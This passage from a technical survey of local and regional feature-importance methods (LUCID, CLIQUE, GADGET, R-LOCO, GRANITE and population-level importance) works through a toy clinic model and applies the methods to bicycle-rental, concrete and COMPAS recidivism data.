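$$\mathrm{LUCID}_j(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X_j', x_{-j}) - f(x))^2\big], \qquad X_j' \sim P(X_j \mid X_{-j} = x_{-j}).$$

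Measuring a feature's importance with the individual's context held fixed is conditional replacement for a single individual. Averaging the result over the population gives conditional permutation importance, computed on the model's predictions instead of its errors.

For a carrier in the clinic, +1 and −1 are equally plausible values of marker A. Half of the replacements leave the score unchanged, and the other half reverse its sign, which gives a squared change of 4. Marker A's importance is therefore 2. Replacing marker B never changes a carrier's score, so its importance is 0. Replacing the variant turns the carrier into a non-carrier half of the time, which changes the score only if the markers differ.

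| Patient | Marker A | Marker B | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier, markers agree | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrier, markers disagree | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Non-carrier, markers agree | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Non-carrier, markers disagree | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average over all patients | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The individual rows show which test a patient could skip, and three features tie in the bottom row. Unlike attributions, the scores in a row do not add up to the prediction. For a carrier whose markers disagree, marker A and the variant each score 2, because each gets full credit for the interaction between them.

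### Dispersion and displacement

With squared differences, a LUCID score has two parts. The average squared distance between a fixed number and a random one is the variance of the random number plus the squared distance from its mean, so

$$\mathrm{LUCID}_j(x) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[f(X_j', x_{-j})\big]}_{\text{dispersion}} + \underbrace{\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X_j', x_{-j})]\big)^2}_{\text{displacement}}.$$

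Dispersion measures how much the prediction would vary across plausible values of the feature. Displacement measures how far the person's actual prediction lies from the average of those predictions. Marker A has a score of 2 for a carrier. The possible predictions, +1 and −1, have a variance of 1, and the actual prediction is 1 away from their mean of 0, so dispersion and displacement each contribute 1.

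Displacement is LOCO for one individual, provided that the model without the feature is the best possible predictor of the full model's output, meaning that it predicts the mean in the formula. The two parts have equal averages over the whole population, so conditional permutation importance is twice LOCO. Wang and colleagues show that a similar split holds for some other losses, including a common one for predicted probabilities, but the two averages can differ for those losses.

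The two parts, displacement and dispersion, can be very different for an individual. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1$ with a single standard normal feature. Someone with $x_1 = 0$ has a displacement of 0, because the prediction is what we would have guessed without the feature. Their dispersion is still 1, because we could not have known in advance that $x_1$ would be 0. Dispersion depends only on the person's other features, so we can compute it before measuring the feature of interest.

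In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, the choice of which part to include changes the ranking of features. The model adds 20 to $x_1$ for the 2% of people with the most extreme values of $x_2$. For everyone else, the prediction is only 0.4 away from what we would guess without $x_2$, so the individual LOCO score of $x_2$ is 0.16. Its LUCID score is 8, because a plausible replacement has a 2% chance of changing the prediction by 20. Most people's $x_1$ scores fall between 0.16 and 8, and the two measures rank the features differently for 67.4% of people. Neither ranking is wrong, because LOCO describes how this person's value of $x_2$ changed the prediction, while LUCID also counts how other plausible values could have changed it.

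A LUCID score of zero means that practically no plausible replacement for the feature's value changes the prediction. The model may not use the feature for this person, or all its plausible values may lead to the same output. The other features may also already determine its value, so that there is nothing to replace it with.

### Estimating the scores

The definition requires the distribution of each feature given all the others, which must be estimated. Wang and colleagues do the following for each feature.

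1. Split the data into five parts and use four of them to fit a model of the feature's whole distribution given the other features.
2. For each person in the remaining part, draw 1,000 replacement values from the distribution for people with the same other features.
3. Put each value into the person's record, leave everything else unchanged, and compute the prediction.
4. Average the squared differences between these predictions and the original one.

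Repeating this with each part held out gives everyone a score. The distribution model, DR-BART, sums many small decision trees to capture the feature's spread as well as its average. An extra random input lets the fitted distribution be lopsided or have several peaks. For yes-or-no features, estimating a probability is enough.

Small errors in the estimated distribution cause only small errors in the scores. If predictions lie between 0 and 1, and the estimate misplaces 5% of the probability for some person, that person's score is off by at most 0.1. Because the fitting is Bayesian, it produces many versions of the distribution that are compatible with the data. Computing the score under each version gives a credible interval, a range that should contain the true score with a stated probability.

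### Tests with known answers

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five simulated models for which they could calculate the exact scores, with 5,000 cases each. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated scores for $x_1$, averaged over 50 repetitions. Residual shuffling, from Fisher and colleagues, predicts the feature and shuffles the prediction errors. Subgroup shuffling uses a tree to divide the data into groups and shuffles within them.

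| Simulation | LUCID | Residual shuffling | Subgroup shuffling | Marginal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correlated | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.54 |
| Unequal variance | 0.37 | 2.56 | 1.08 | 2.01 |
| Interacting dependence | 0.51 | 1.60 | 78.09 | 80.01 |
| Extreme values | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The switching model is the clinic's model with normally distributed features. It predicts $x_1$ if $x_3$ is positive and $x_2$ otherwise. The exact score of $x_1$ is $x_1^2 + 1$ when $x_3$ is positive and 0 when it is not, and all three features have a global average of 1. LUCID gave $x_1$ a score of exactly 0 wherever the model ignored it. SHAP, conditional SHAP, LIME and a refitted version of individual LOCO gave it nonzero scores in every such case. LOCO's nonzero scores came from small errors in the refitted model. Marginal replacement was more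 accurate than LUCID here because the features are independent, so there is no dependence to estimate.

In the unequal-variance simulation, wrong individual scores average to the right global score. The model is $f(x) = x_1$, and given $x_2$, the feature $x_1$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $|x_2|$. The exact score is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. Residual shuffling pools everyone's prediction errors and gives $x_1^2 + 1$, even with a perfect prediction of the mean and unlimited data. Both scores average 2 over the population, so checking the global score would not reveal the error. For a person with $x_1 = x_2 = 0.1$, the exact score is 0.02, but residual shuffling gives 1.01, about 50 times too high. Wang and colleagues prove that any method that uses the same replacement distribution for everybody has a mean squared error of at least 2 in this simulation.

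In the fourth simulation, $x_1$ averages 2 when $x_2$ and $x_3$ have opposite signs and −2 when they have the same sign. Neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ predicts $x_1$ on its own, so a tree that splits on one feature at a time finds no useful first split. Subgroup shuffling therefore did little better than marginal replacement.

Wang and colleagues checked the credible intervals on the cases where the model uses $x_1$. The 95% intervals contained the true score in 92.9% to 99.4% of these cases. Coverage was lowest in the unequal-variance simulation, where a few cases with very large spread are hard to estimate. It was highest in the switching model, where the intervals were wider than necessary, with an average width of 0.91 against an average score of 2.

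The individual scores can still be far off in harder settings. In a further simulation, $x_1$ depended on nine other features and its scores averaged 20. The root mean squared error was about 15 with 300 cases and still about 11 with 3,000. Wide variation in scores between people inflates these errors, and the other methods did much worse. But an analyst with a few hundred records should not rely much on one person's score when the feature depends on many others.

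### Rush hour

Wang and colleagues also applied LUCID to 8,645 hourly records of bicycle rentals from 2011. They trained boosted trees to predict rentals from the hour, temperature, humidity, season and whether it was a working day. The importance of the hour peaked sharply during the morning and evening commutes on working days, but these peaks were largely absent on days off. Gkolemis and colleagues' heterogeneity score had already indicated that the hour's effect differed between days, but a single number could not show when the effect differed.

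The two parts of the score, dispersion and displacement, help explain the peaks. Across all the records, dispersion made up 51.3% of the hour's importance and displacement 48.7%, close to the equal split that the theory predicts. Displacement dominated at commuting times on working days because the predicted number of rentals was far above the average over other plausible hours. Displacement could also dominate late at night, when the prediction could be far below that average. Around midday, the prediction was closer to average, and dispersion accounted for more of the score.

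Temperature was also more important at some times of day than at others, but its scores need more careful interpretation. The other features, especially the season, predict temperature well, which limits how much LUCID's replacements can vary. On a winter day, LUCID draws replacements mostly from winter temperatures, whereas marginal replacement would also use summer ones. This limit affects temperature's scores, whereas the hour is almost unpredictable from the other features, so its scores mostly reflect how the model responds to it.

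### Redundant features

As a result, two features that carry the same information can each score near zero even if the model depends heavily on that information. In the earlier model $f(x) = x_1$ with two correlated features, both LUCID scores are 0 if $x_2$ is a perfect copy of $x_1$, although the prediction still equals $x_1$.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by scoring features as a group, drawing replacements for all the members together, given only the features outside the group. For the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$, the average group score is 2 regardless of their correlation. In the bicycle data, the group score of temperature, humidity and season was well above the sum of their individual scores during the day, especially in the evening rush hour. Most of that gap came from temperature and season.

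To choose groups, Wang and colleagues suggest checking how well the features predict one another. The hour and the working-day indicator explain only about 10% of the variance in the three weather features. Knowing two of the weather features reduces the remaining variance in the third by 41%. These figures support a joint score for the three. For humidity and season alone, the corresponding reduction is only 5%, so grouping them adds little. The choice also depends on what one wants to learn. For example, tests that a clinic orders as a single panel form a natural group.

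### What a LUCID score leaves out

LUCID explains a fixed model, so if a clinic's model ignores a marker, the marker scores zero for every patient, however well it would predict the disease. Wang and colleagues leave extending the method to the outcome itself for future work. The scores are also never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

The computation can be slow and use a lot of memory, because each feature needs its own distribution model. On a credit data set with 102,209 records and 10 features, processing one feature took about two and a half hours and up to 42 gigabytes of memory. On 1,000 records with 60 features, it took 37 seconds per feature. These models are fitted once, and scoring a new person afterwards requires only drawing replacement values and running the prediction model.

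### CLIQUE and its shared replacement values

A cheaper method gives the same answer as LUCID in the clinic. Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, call it CLIQUE. The "conditional" in the title refers to interactions: a feature is conditionally important if its effect depends on the other features. It does not refer to conditional replacement, which CLIQUE does not use. For case $i$ and feature $j$, the score is

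$$V_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L\big(y_i, f(\tilde x_i(j,m))\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big),$$

where $\tilde x_i(j,m)$ is the case with feature $j$ set to the $m$-th of $M$ values. These values are quantiles of the feature, spread over its observed range, and they are the same for every case. The prediction comes from a model trained without case $i$. Fixed quantiles make the scores less noisy than random shuffling would, and Bladen and colleagues found that the scores settled at around 15 to 20 values. They used 25.

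If the prediction for a case does not depend on a feature, every term in the sum equals the original loss and the score is exactly zero. In the clinic, with squared error and a model that makes no mistakes, a carrier's score is 2 for marker A and 0 for marker B.

Bladen and colleagues tested this property on simulated data in which some features had no effect in part of the input space. In one simulation, the outcome was 1 if two features were both above −1/3 and 0 otherwise, so the first feature had no effect when the second was below −1/3. They scaled each method's largest score to 1 and measured how far the scores in that region were from zero. The average distance was 0.009 for CLIQUE, 0.232 for SHAP and 0.411 for LIME. Across all four such comparisons, the average was between 0.009 and 0.043 for CLIQUE and between 0.164 and 0.358 for SHAP. These comparisons test a property that CLIQUE's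 formula guarantees, and Bladen and colleagues warn against treating the results as a general ranking of the methods. LIME also recovered the pattern once they narrowed the neighbourhood in which it fits its linear model, but there is no accepted rule for choosing that width on real data.

A larger simulation resembles the clinic more closely. It had 100 features, and every pair had a correlation of 0.5. Five features affected the outcome only when a binary switch was on, another five only when it was off, and the other 90 had no effect. CLIQUE gave a feature from the first set more importance when the switch was on, and a feature from the second set more when it was off. SHAP values barely differed between the two conditions.

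In data on the strength of 1,030 concrete samples, Bladen and colleagues found that the amount of cement mattered more in younger concrete. Cement's average CLIQUE score was 1.68 times as high for samples up to 75 days old as for older ones, and its mean absolute SHAP value was 1.36 times as high.

CLIQUE's weakness is that it uses the same replacement values for everyone. It ignores what an individual's other features reveal about the one being replaced, and it evaluates the model on combinations that may never occur, as Bladen and colleagues acknowledge. In Wang and colleagues' simulation with correlated features, CLIQUE's mean squared error was 4.57, about the same as for other marginal replacement methods and far above LUCID's 0.003. The comparison is a little unfair because the errors were measured against LUCID's exact scores, while CLIQUE measures how the model responds over the feature's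 whole range. Like marginal replacement in general, CLIQUE may measure the right quantity for an auditor of a deployed model.

The other difference is that CLIQUE needs the true outcome for each case, because it compares errors, whereas LUCID compares predictions and does not need it. A hospital could compute CLIQUE scores for last year's patients, but not for a new patient whose outcome is still unknown.

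## Importance within regions of the data

LUCID's scores show which features matter for each patient, but a clinic with 10,000 patients would have 10,000 rows of scores to read. Regional scores are a compromise between those rows and a single global average. The analyst divides the data into groups in which a feature matters in the same way, then reports one score or curve for each group.

For the clinic's model, the right way to divide the data is by carrier status. Marker A then has a LOCO score of 1 and marker B a score of 0 among carriers, and these scores are reversed among non-carriers.

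The gene variant has a score of zero in both groups because every patient within a group has the same variant status, but its global LOCO score is as high as either marker's. A reader who looks only at the regional scores will miss a feature that defines the regions, because it appears only in their description.

The analyst also has to recompute the scores within each region, because the carriers' existing Shapley values are computed relative to the whole population and so still assign some credit to marker B.

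Dividing by carrier status is easy here because we know how the model works. For a real model, an algorithm has to find the regions.

### Clusters and trees of individual curves

*VINE* (Britton, 2019), an early algorithm, starts from individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. It clusters curves with similar slopes and describes each cluster with a single-split decision tree, then merges clusters with nearly the same description. For hourly bicycle rentals, VINE separated out weekends and holidays, when the rush-hour peaks were much weaker.

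Another of its clusters showed unusually low rentals on spring days between July and December, which do not exist. The algorithm had changed the month in each record but not the season, so this cluster is an artefact of marginal replacement.

Another weakness is that VINE's clusters may have no simple description, because it forms them from the curves alone. In the clinic, the curve for the gene variant rises for patients with A high and B low, falls for patients with A low and B high, and is flat for everyone else. The best single-split description of the rising cluster is "marker A is high" (or, equally good, "marker B is low"), but only half of the patients who fit that description have a rising curve.

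*REPID* (2022) introduced a method that considers only groups with a simple description. It divides the data with a decision tree and chooses each split to make the ICE curves within the two parts as similar as possible. In one of its simulations, the outcome is

$$y = 0.2x_1 - 8x_2 + 8x_2\,\mathbb{1}[x_1 > 0] + 16x_2\,\mathbb{1}[x_3 = 0] + \text{noise},$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The effect of $x_2$ depends on the other two features, and the four possible slopes are equally common.

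| Slope of $x_2$ | $x_1 > 0$ | $x_1 \le 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3 = 0$ | 16 | 8 |
| $x_3 = 1$ | 0 | −8 |

The slopes average 4, although no case has a slope of 4, and their variance is 80. Splitting on $x_3$ lowers the variance within each half to 16, an 80% reduction, while splitting on $x_1$ lowers it only to 64, a 20% reduction. A tree fit to these slopes would split on $x_3$ first and then on $x_1$ within each half, which gives four regions with one slope each.

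REPID finds regions for one feature at a time, so an analyst with ten features may end up with ten different divisions of the same data.

### One division for several features

Herbinger and colleagues generalised REPID to GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects), in which several features can share the same regions. The analyst chooses which features' effects to describe and which features the tree may split on, and the two sets can be the same.

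For every possible split, GADGET divides the data in two and centres the individual curves within each part. It then sums the squared distances between the curves and their average, over all the people in the part and all the features of interest. GADGET makes the split with the smallest total and repeats the process within each part until a stopping rule applies.

In the clinic's model, before any split, a carrier's centred curve for marker A runs from −1 to +1, and a non-carrier's is flat at 0. The average curve runs from −1/2 to +1/2, so each patient's curve is 1/2 away from it at both values of the marker. The squared distances add up to a spread of 1/2 per patient. The table gives this spread for each feature after each possible first split.

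| First split | Marker A | Marker B | Variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| On marker A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| On marker B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| On the variant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting on either marker removes half of the spread, and splitting on the variant removes all of it. GADGET therefore finds carrier status without anyone having to specify in advance that it matters.

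Herbinger and colleagues prove that the spread always reaches zero after enough splits if the tree may split on every feature that interacts with the features of interest. The joint effect of the features of interest within each region is then a sum of one curve per feature.

In a test on simulated data, the outcome was $3x_1$ when $x_3$ was positive and $-3x_1$ otherwise, plus $x_3$ and some noise. The global curve for $x_1$ in a fitted neural network was nearly flat. GADGET split the data once, at $x_3 = -0.003$, and this removed 99% of the spread. The slopes for $x_1$ in the two regions were about −2.9 and 2.9.

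GADGET can also measure individual effects with Shapley values or accumulated local effects (ALE) instead of ICE curves. ALE measures how the prediction changes over short intervals of a feature, using only the cases in each interval. The choice matters when features are correlated. Herbinger and colleagues repeated the simulation 30 times with a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_3$. With a neural network, GADGET chose the wrong first feature in 30% of runs with ICE curves, 3% with Shapley values, and 0% with ALE. At correlations up to 0.7, all three versions always chose the right feature. ICE curves do worst at high correlation because they rely on extrapolation.

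### Recidivism scores and bicycle rentals

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending was high or low. They trained it on 3,373 Black and white defendants from data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected. The model's features were age, number of prior crimes, whether the charge was a felony, ethnicity and gender.

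On average, the predicted risk was slightly higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and slightly higher for women than for men. GADGET split the defendants at about age 32 and then split each age group by the number of prior crimes. Splitting the data into these four regions removed 86% of the spread in the individual curves.

The gaps by ethnicity and gender remained small for older defendants with few prior crimes and for younger defendants with many. They were larger for older defendants with many prior crimes and for younger defendants with few. This may be because age and criminal record point to different levels of risk in these two groups, which leaves more room for the other features to change the prediction. An auditor who looked only at the average gaps would have underestimated the gaps for these two groups.

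The result describes a model that imitates the scores, so it can't show how COMPAS itself works. Ethnicity may also stand in for information that COMPAS uses but the five features leave out.

Herbinger and colleagues applied GADGET to a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, using only the two features that their interaction test had flagged, the hour and the working-day indicator. GADGET split the data once, on the working-day indicator, and this split removed 88% of the spread for these two features.

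They then added temperature to both lists because other researchers had found that it interacts with the hour. GADGET still split on working days first, then split the working days by temperature. This removed a further 15% of the spread in the hour's effects but only 3% of the spread in temperature's effects. A feature can therefore be useful for defining regions even if its own effect hardly varies between them.

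### Grouping people by lost accuracy

Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO to fix the leak in Shapley values. It groups people by the features needed for their predictions.

1. Fit a model with all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
2. For each person, record how much the loss rises when each feature is missing.
3. Cluster people with similar rows of losses.
4. Give everyone in a cluster the cluster's average row.

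R-LOCO assigns a new person to the cluster whose members have the most similar features, so it doesn't need that person's outcome. The published rule sums the distances to all members of a cluster, which favours small clusters. Averaging them would avoid this.

In the clinic, with squared error and the best possible models, each patient's row is half of their LUCID scores. For example, a carrier whose markers disagree has losses of 1 for marker A, 0 for marker B and 1 for the variant. With two clusters, the tightest grouping is by carrier status. Carriers then score 1, 0 and 1/2 on the three features, and non-carriers score 0, 1 and 1/2. R-LOCO takes the losses from models fitted to all patients, so the variant keeps its importance, which it loses when scores are recomputed within each region.

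Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies within one region of a piecewise linear model, its scores depend only on that region's formula. If the cluster includes some people from other regions, the error is proportional to their share. But the guarantee can't cover the feature that defines the regions, which here is the variant. If the variant is unknown, the best prediction for a carrier is the average of the two markers, so the carrier's loss for the variant depends on marker B, which the model uses only for non-carriers.

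Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three simulated models with independent features. The simplest is the clinic's model with two markers on each side, so the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6$ is negative and $x_3 + x_4$ when it is positive. The second model has curved effects, and the third has products of features in four regions. For each case, they counted how many of the active features were among the method's top-ranked ones, leaving out the features that define the regions. The table gives the percentage of active features found, averaged over 50 runs.

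| Method | Linear effects | Curved effects | Products of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the original features | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Global LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME (local linear models) | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

Global LOCO scores 50% because it ranks the features the same way for every data point, so it is right on only one side of the switch. For the model with products, picking features at random would also score 50%, so R-LOCO's 67% is a modest improvement. The gap between 67% and 94% shows that the clustering step caused most of R-LOCO's errors.

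The 41% for Shapley values is much lower than the leak alone would produce. In the simplest model, as in the clinic, a feature's exact Shapley value is three quarters of the feature's value if it is active and one quarter if it is not. Ranking features by the size of these Shapley values would find about 80% of the active ones, compared with 40% for picking at random. Much of the difference may come from how Amoukou and Brunel estimated the Shapley values. It is also debatable whether the remaining 20% are errors. If $x_1$ is 0.01, it is active but contributes almost nothing to the prediction, so a low rank is reasonable.

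R-LOCO also did well with boosted-tree models on real data. Amoukou and Brunel set each method's highest-ranked features to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. On a diabetes data set, zeroing R-LOCO's top features caused the largest drop. On Californian house prices, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, and a method that looks for regions where explanations agree was slightly better after that. Clustering people by their Shapley values did no better than using the Shapley values directly. Setting features to zero can create unrealistic cases, so the results partly reflect how the models extrapolate.

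### R-LOCO's own counterexample

Amoukou and Brunel also give a model whose regions R-LOCO can't find:

$$f(x) = x_2 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(x_1),$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}(x_1)$ is −1 if $x_1$ is negative and +1 otherwise. The prediction rises with $x_2$ in one region and falls with it in the other. Suppose that $x_1$ is equally likely to have either sign and that $x_2$ is symmetric around zero.

Without $x_1$, the best prediction is the average of $x_2$ and $-x_2$, which is 0. Without $x_2$, the best prediction is also 0, because $x_2$ averages zero. Both squared errors are therefore $x_2^2$, and the row of losses is $(x_2^2, x_2^2)$ whatever the sign of $x_1$. Clustering these rows would separate people with large $|x_2|$ from people with small $|x_2|$, and mix the two regions in every cluster.

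Adding the signed errors, $f - 0$ for each feature, to the rows does not let a clustering algorithm recover the sign of $x_1$, because every entry depends only on the prediction. Amoukou and Brunel suggest this addition and conclude that a clustering algorithm could then easily separate the regions, since the errors are $-x_2$ in one region and $x_2$ in the other. But a person with $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$ and a person with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.5$ both have a prediction of −0.5. Their extended rows are identical, $(0.25, 0.25, -0.5, -0.5)$, although they belong to different regions.

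Whether this is a failure depends on what the regions are for. The two features are equally important in both regions, so R-LOCO's scores are correct as measures of importance. The direction of $x_2$'s effect differs between the regions, but a loss doesn't measure direction. GADGET compares curves, and its simulation with slopes of 3 and −3 has almost the same form as this model. R-LOCO could therefore help an analyst decide which measurements to collect, but finding out what a higher value does to the prediction requires a method based on curves.

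### Regions where explanations agree

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues look for regions where importance measures agree, because agreement between measures that count interactions differently suggests little interaction. For a carrier in the clinic, marker B has a pure effect of $x_2/2$ but a full effect of 0. If we restrict the data to carriers, both effects are 0.

The GRANITE algorithm grows a decision tree using two measures that the analyst chooses. For each candidate split, it recomputes both measures within the two parts and adds up their differences. It makes the split with the smallest total, within limits on the depth of the tree and the size of the regions. Afterwards it removes splits that reduced the disagreement too little to justify an extra region.

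In tests on bicycle rentals, the researchers used one part of the data to find regions and another to measure the remaining disagreement. The table shows the remaining disagreement for a boosted-tree model as a percentage of the disagreement without any split.

| Measures compared | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curves and their average | 30% | 12% | 4% |
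| Permutation and conditional permutation importance | 26% | 6% | 3% |

The second comparison shows that dividing the data into regions can also reduce the disagreement between marginal and conditional replacement. Within the regions of the deepest tree, the features were nearly uncorrelated, and the two kinds of replacement gave nearly the same results. This agreement does not show that either measure is the right one for the analyst's question.

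The ranking of features also differed between regions. In the early morning, no feature had much importance. Later in the day, temperature mattered more than the year on days off, and the year mattered more on working days. A global ranking would have to place one above the other for all hours and days.

### Keeping only the useful splits

A split can make individual effects more alike without adding much to what the analyst already knows. Effector, software by Gkolemis and colleagues, therefore checks whether each split helps to reproduce the model's predictions. It starts with one curve per feature and keeps that curve if the feature's heterogeneity score is low.

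For the other features, Effector searches for regions one feature at a time, as REPID does. In the neural network for bicycle rentals, it first split the hour's effect into working days and days off. It then split days off by temperature and working days by year, since the service grew between 2011 and 2012. These splits reduced the spread of individual effects around the hour's curves from 96 rentals to 55.

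Effector then adds the candidate splits one feature at a time and keeps those that raise the explained share of the network's variance by at least one percentage point. The split for the hour added 18.7 points and the split for temperature another 1.1, which brought the total to 90.2%.

Separate curves for the working-day indicator would have added 5.5 points on their own, but they made the result worse once the hour was split into regions. The interaction between the hour and the working day can go into either feature's curves, and putting it into both counts it twice. Effector rejected the split for the year for the same reason. Without this check, the report would have included more regional plots and described the model less accurately.

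### How many regions

Regions work best when an effect changes abruptly, as it does between carriers and non-carriers, and less well when it changes smoothly. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1x_2$ and $x_2$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The slope of $x_1$ is then $x_2$, which has a variance of 1/3. Dividing the data into $K$ equal intervals of $x_2$ leaves a variance of $1/(3K^2)$ within each interval. Two regions remove 75% of the variance and four remove 94%, but no finite number removes all of it.

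More regions also mean fewer people in each. If a score is an average over $n$ people, dividing them into $K$ equal regions multiplies the standard error of each region's score by about $\sqrt{K}$, so four regions double it. The best number of regions therefore depends on both the model and the amount of data, and an analyst with a few hundred cases may have to accept regions that still contain some interaction.

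All of these methods need a rule for when to stop dividing the data. For GADGET, Herbinger and colleagues recommend trees with three to six levels, and splitting further only if the improvement is at least 10% to 25% of the previous split's. In their simulations and examples, they required at least 40 to 100 cases per region. GRANITE's default minimum is 20, which seems low for a score that someone will report with confidence. For R-LOCO, Amoukou and Brunel found that using more clusters than the true number of regions did little harm as long as the clusters were large enough. With 2, 4, 8 or 20 clusters, R-LOCO found between 96% and 98% of the active features in the simplest model.

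The results still depend on the algorithm. Herbinger and colleagues simulated an outcome with five true regions and ran GADGET 30 times with each of several settings. It found between 2 and 16 regions. The median was 5 with ICE curves, 2 with Shapley values that GADGET did not recompute after each split, and 7 or 9 with ALE, depending on the model. Two models that fit the same data equally well can also have different regions, because they may have learned different interactions.

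The results on the bicycle data are somewhat reassuring. VINE, GADGET, GRANITE and Effector all separated working days from days off, although the models they explained included boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network. LUCID, which doesn't use regions, also found that the hour mattered most at commuting times on working days. Smaller splits, such as those by temperature or year, varied between analyses. An analyst can check how reliable a split is by repeating the search with another model or sample, and by measuring the remaining spread on data that the search did not use.

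Clustering needs an additional check because the clusters may not correspond to anything recognisable. Amoukou and Brunel fitted a decision tree to predict which cluster each case belonged to. For R-LOCO's clusters in the simplest model, the tree split first on the sign of $x_6$, which is the true boundary. When they clustered the original features instead, the tree split first on features that do not define the regions. If no small tree can predict the clusters, the analyst has groups with different scores but can't describe which cases belong to each.

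Results split across many regions are also hard to read. Herbinger and colleagues applied GADGET to a spam filter with 57 features. They removed features whose effects varied little, then those that failed the interaction test, which left 12. Splitting the data into five regions reduced the spread in these features' effects by 67%. The analyst examines 12 plots instead of 57, but with one curve per region, they contain 60 curves.

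GRANITE can produce fewer regions by ignoring interactions between pairs of features and splitting only to remove more complicated ones. For bicycle rentals, this gave a single split, between working days and days off, and a two-dimensional plot of hour and temperature for each region. Higher temperatures raised rentals most at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon on days off. A plot of two features is harder to read than a curve, but it can show a smooth interaction without cutting it into arbitrary pieces.

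Splitting a smooth interaction into regions also separates people who hardly differ. In the recidivism example, defendants aged 31 and 34 with the same record fall into different regions, with different curves for every feature, even though their risk need not change suddenly at 32.

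## Importance as a function of covariates in the population

Like LUCID, most regional and individual scores describe a fitted model, so they can't show the importance of a marker that the model ignores. To learn what a marker could add to prediction, the clinic needs a score that depends on the outcome and the population, not on the model it uses.

### The best predictor with and without a feature

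Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define such a score by comparing two ideal predictors. Let $V(f)$ measure how well a function $f$ predicts the outcome in the whole population, with higher values for better predictions. Let $f_0$ be the best function of all the features, and $f_{0,-j}$ the best function that does not use feature $j$. The population importance of $j$ is

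$$\psi_j = V(f_0) - V(f_{0,-j}).$$

Population importance cannot be negative, because the best function of all the features could always ignore one of them. With squared error, it equals LOCO computed with the best possible models, so marker B scores 1/2 whichever model the clinic uses.

The score still depends on the choice of $V$. Suppose a disease affects 60% of people with a low test result and 80% of people with a high one, and the two results are equally common. If $V$ is the share of correct yes-or-no guesses, the test has zero importance, because "yes" is the best guess for everyone with or without the test result. If $V$ is $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain, the test's importance is 0.01/0.21, or about 5%.

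A feature's importance also depends on which other features are known. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) illustrates this with an outcome $Y = ZW$ plus noise. $Z$ and $W$ are independent standard normal features, and a third feature $Q$ has correlation $\rho$ with $Z$ and no effect of its own. At $\rho = 0.9$, the population scores are as follows:

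| Population score | $Z$ | $W$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature added to all the others | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley average over all sets | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

$Q$ gets Shapley credit because it helps predict the product when we know $W$ but not $Z$. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen point out that this credit is not an error, since $Q$ carries that information.

Nobody knows the ideal predictors, so analysts fit models in their place. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen split the resulting error into two parts. Estimation error comes from evaluating the fitted models on a limited number of cases, and shrinks with more test data. Model error is the gap between the true importance and the importance the fitted models would show on unlimited test data. For example, linear models fitted to the clinic's data give LOCO scores of 1/4 for marker B and 0 for the gene variant even with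 unlimited test data, but the true scores are both 1/2.

Better predictors can therefore give better importance scores. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that take labelled records as context and predict new cases without further fitting. In simulations where the true values were known, the networks generally recovered population importance about as well as boosted trees and penalised linear regression, and often better. The gains were clearest for the importance of a feature on its own.

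### The gain among people with given characteristics

All of these scores still average over everybody. To restore the context, we can compare the two ideal predictors among people who share some characteristics $C$, such as carrier status or age. Write $\mu(x)$ for the average outcome among people with features $x$, and $\mu_{-j}$ for the average outcome when we know every feature except $j$. With squared error, the importance of $j$ at $C = c$ is

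$$\psi_j(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2 \mid C = c\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu(X))^2 \mid C = c\big].$$

Averaging $\psi_j(c)$ over the population gives the global score. In the clinic, marker A again scores 1 for carriers and 0 for non-carriers. The variant scores 1/2 in both groups. If $C$ instead records whether the markers agree, the variant scores 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree.

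At the other extreme, $C$ can include all the other features. The formula then reduces to the variance of $\mu(X)$ among people with the same values of those features, which is the dispersion part of LUCID with the ideal predictor in place of the fitted model.

*Moving beyond population variable importance* (Dai, Shao and Chen, 2025) calls its version of this idea "individual variable importance". It measures how relevant some covariates are to an outcome among people with specific characteristics, using a ratio of two conditional mean squared errors instead of a difference. The paper's examples include the usefulness of an expensive biomarker for people at a given baseline risk, and the association between two bodily measurements at a given age. $C$ can therefore be a single number that many people share.

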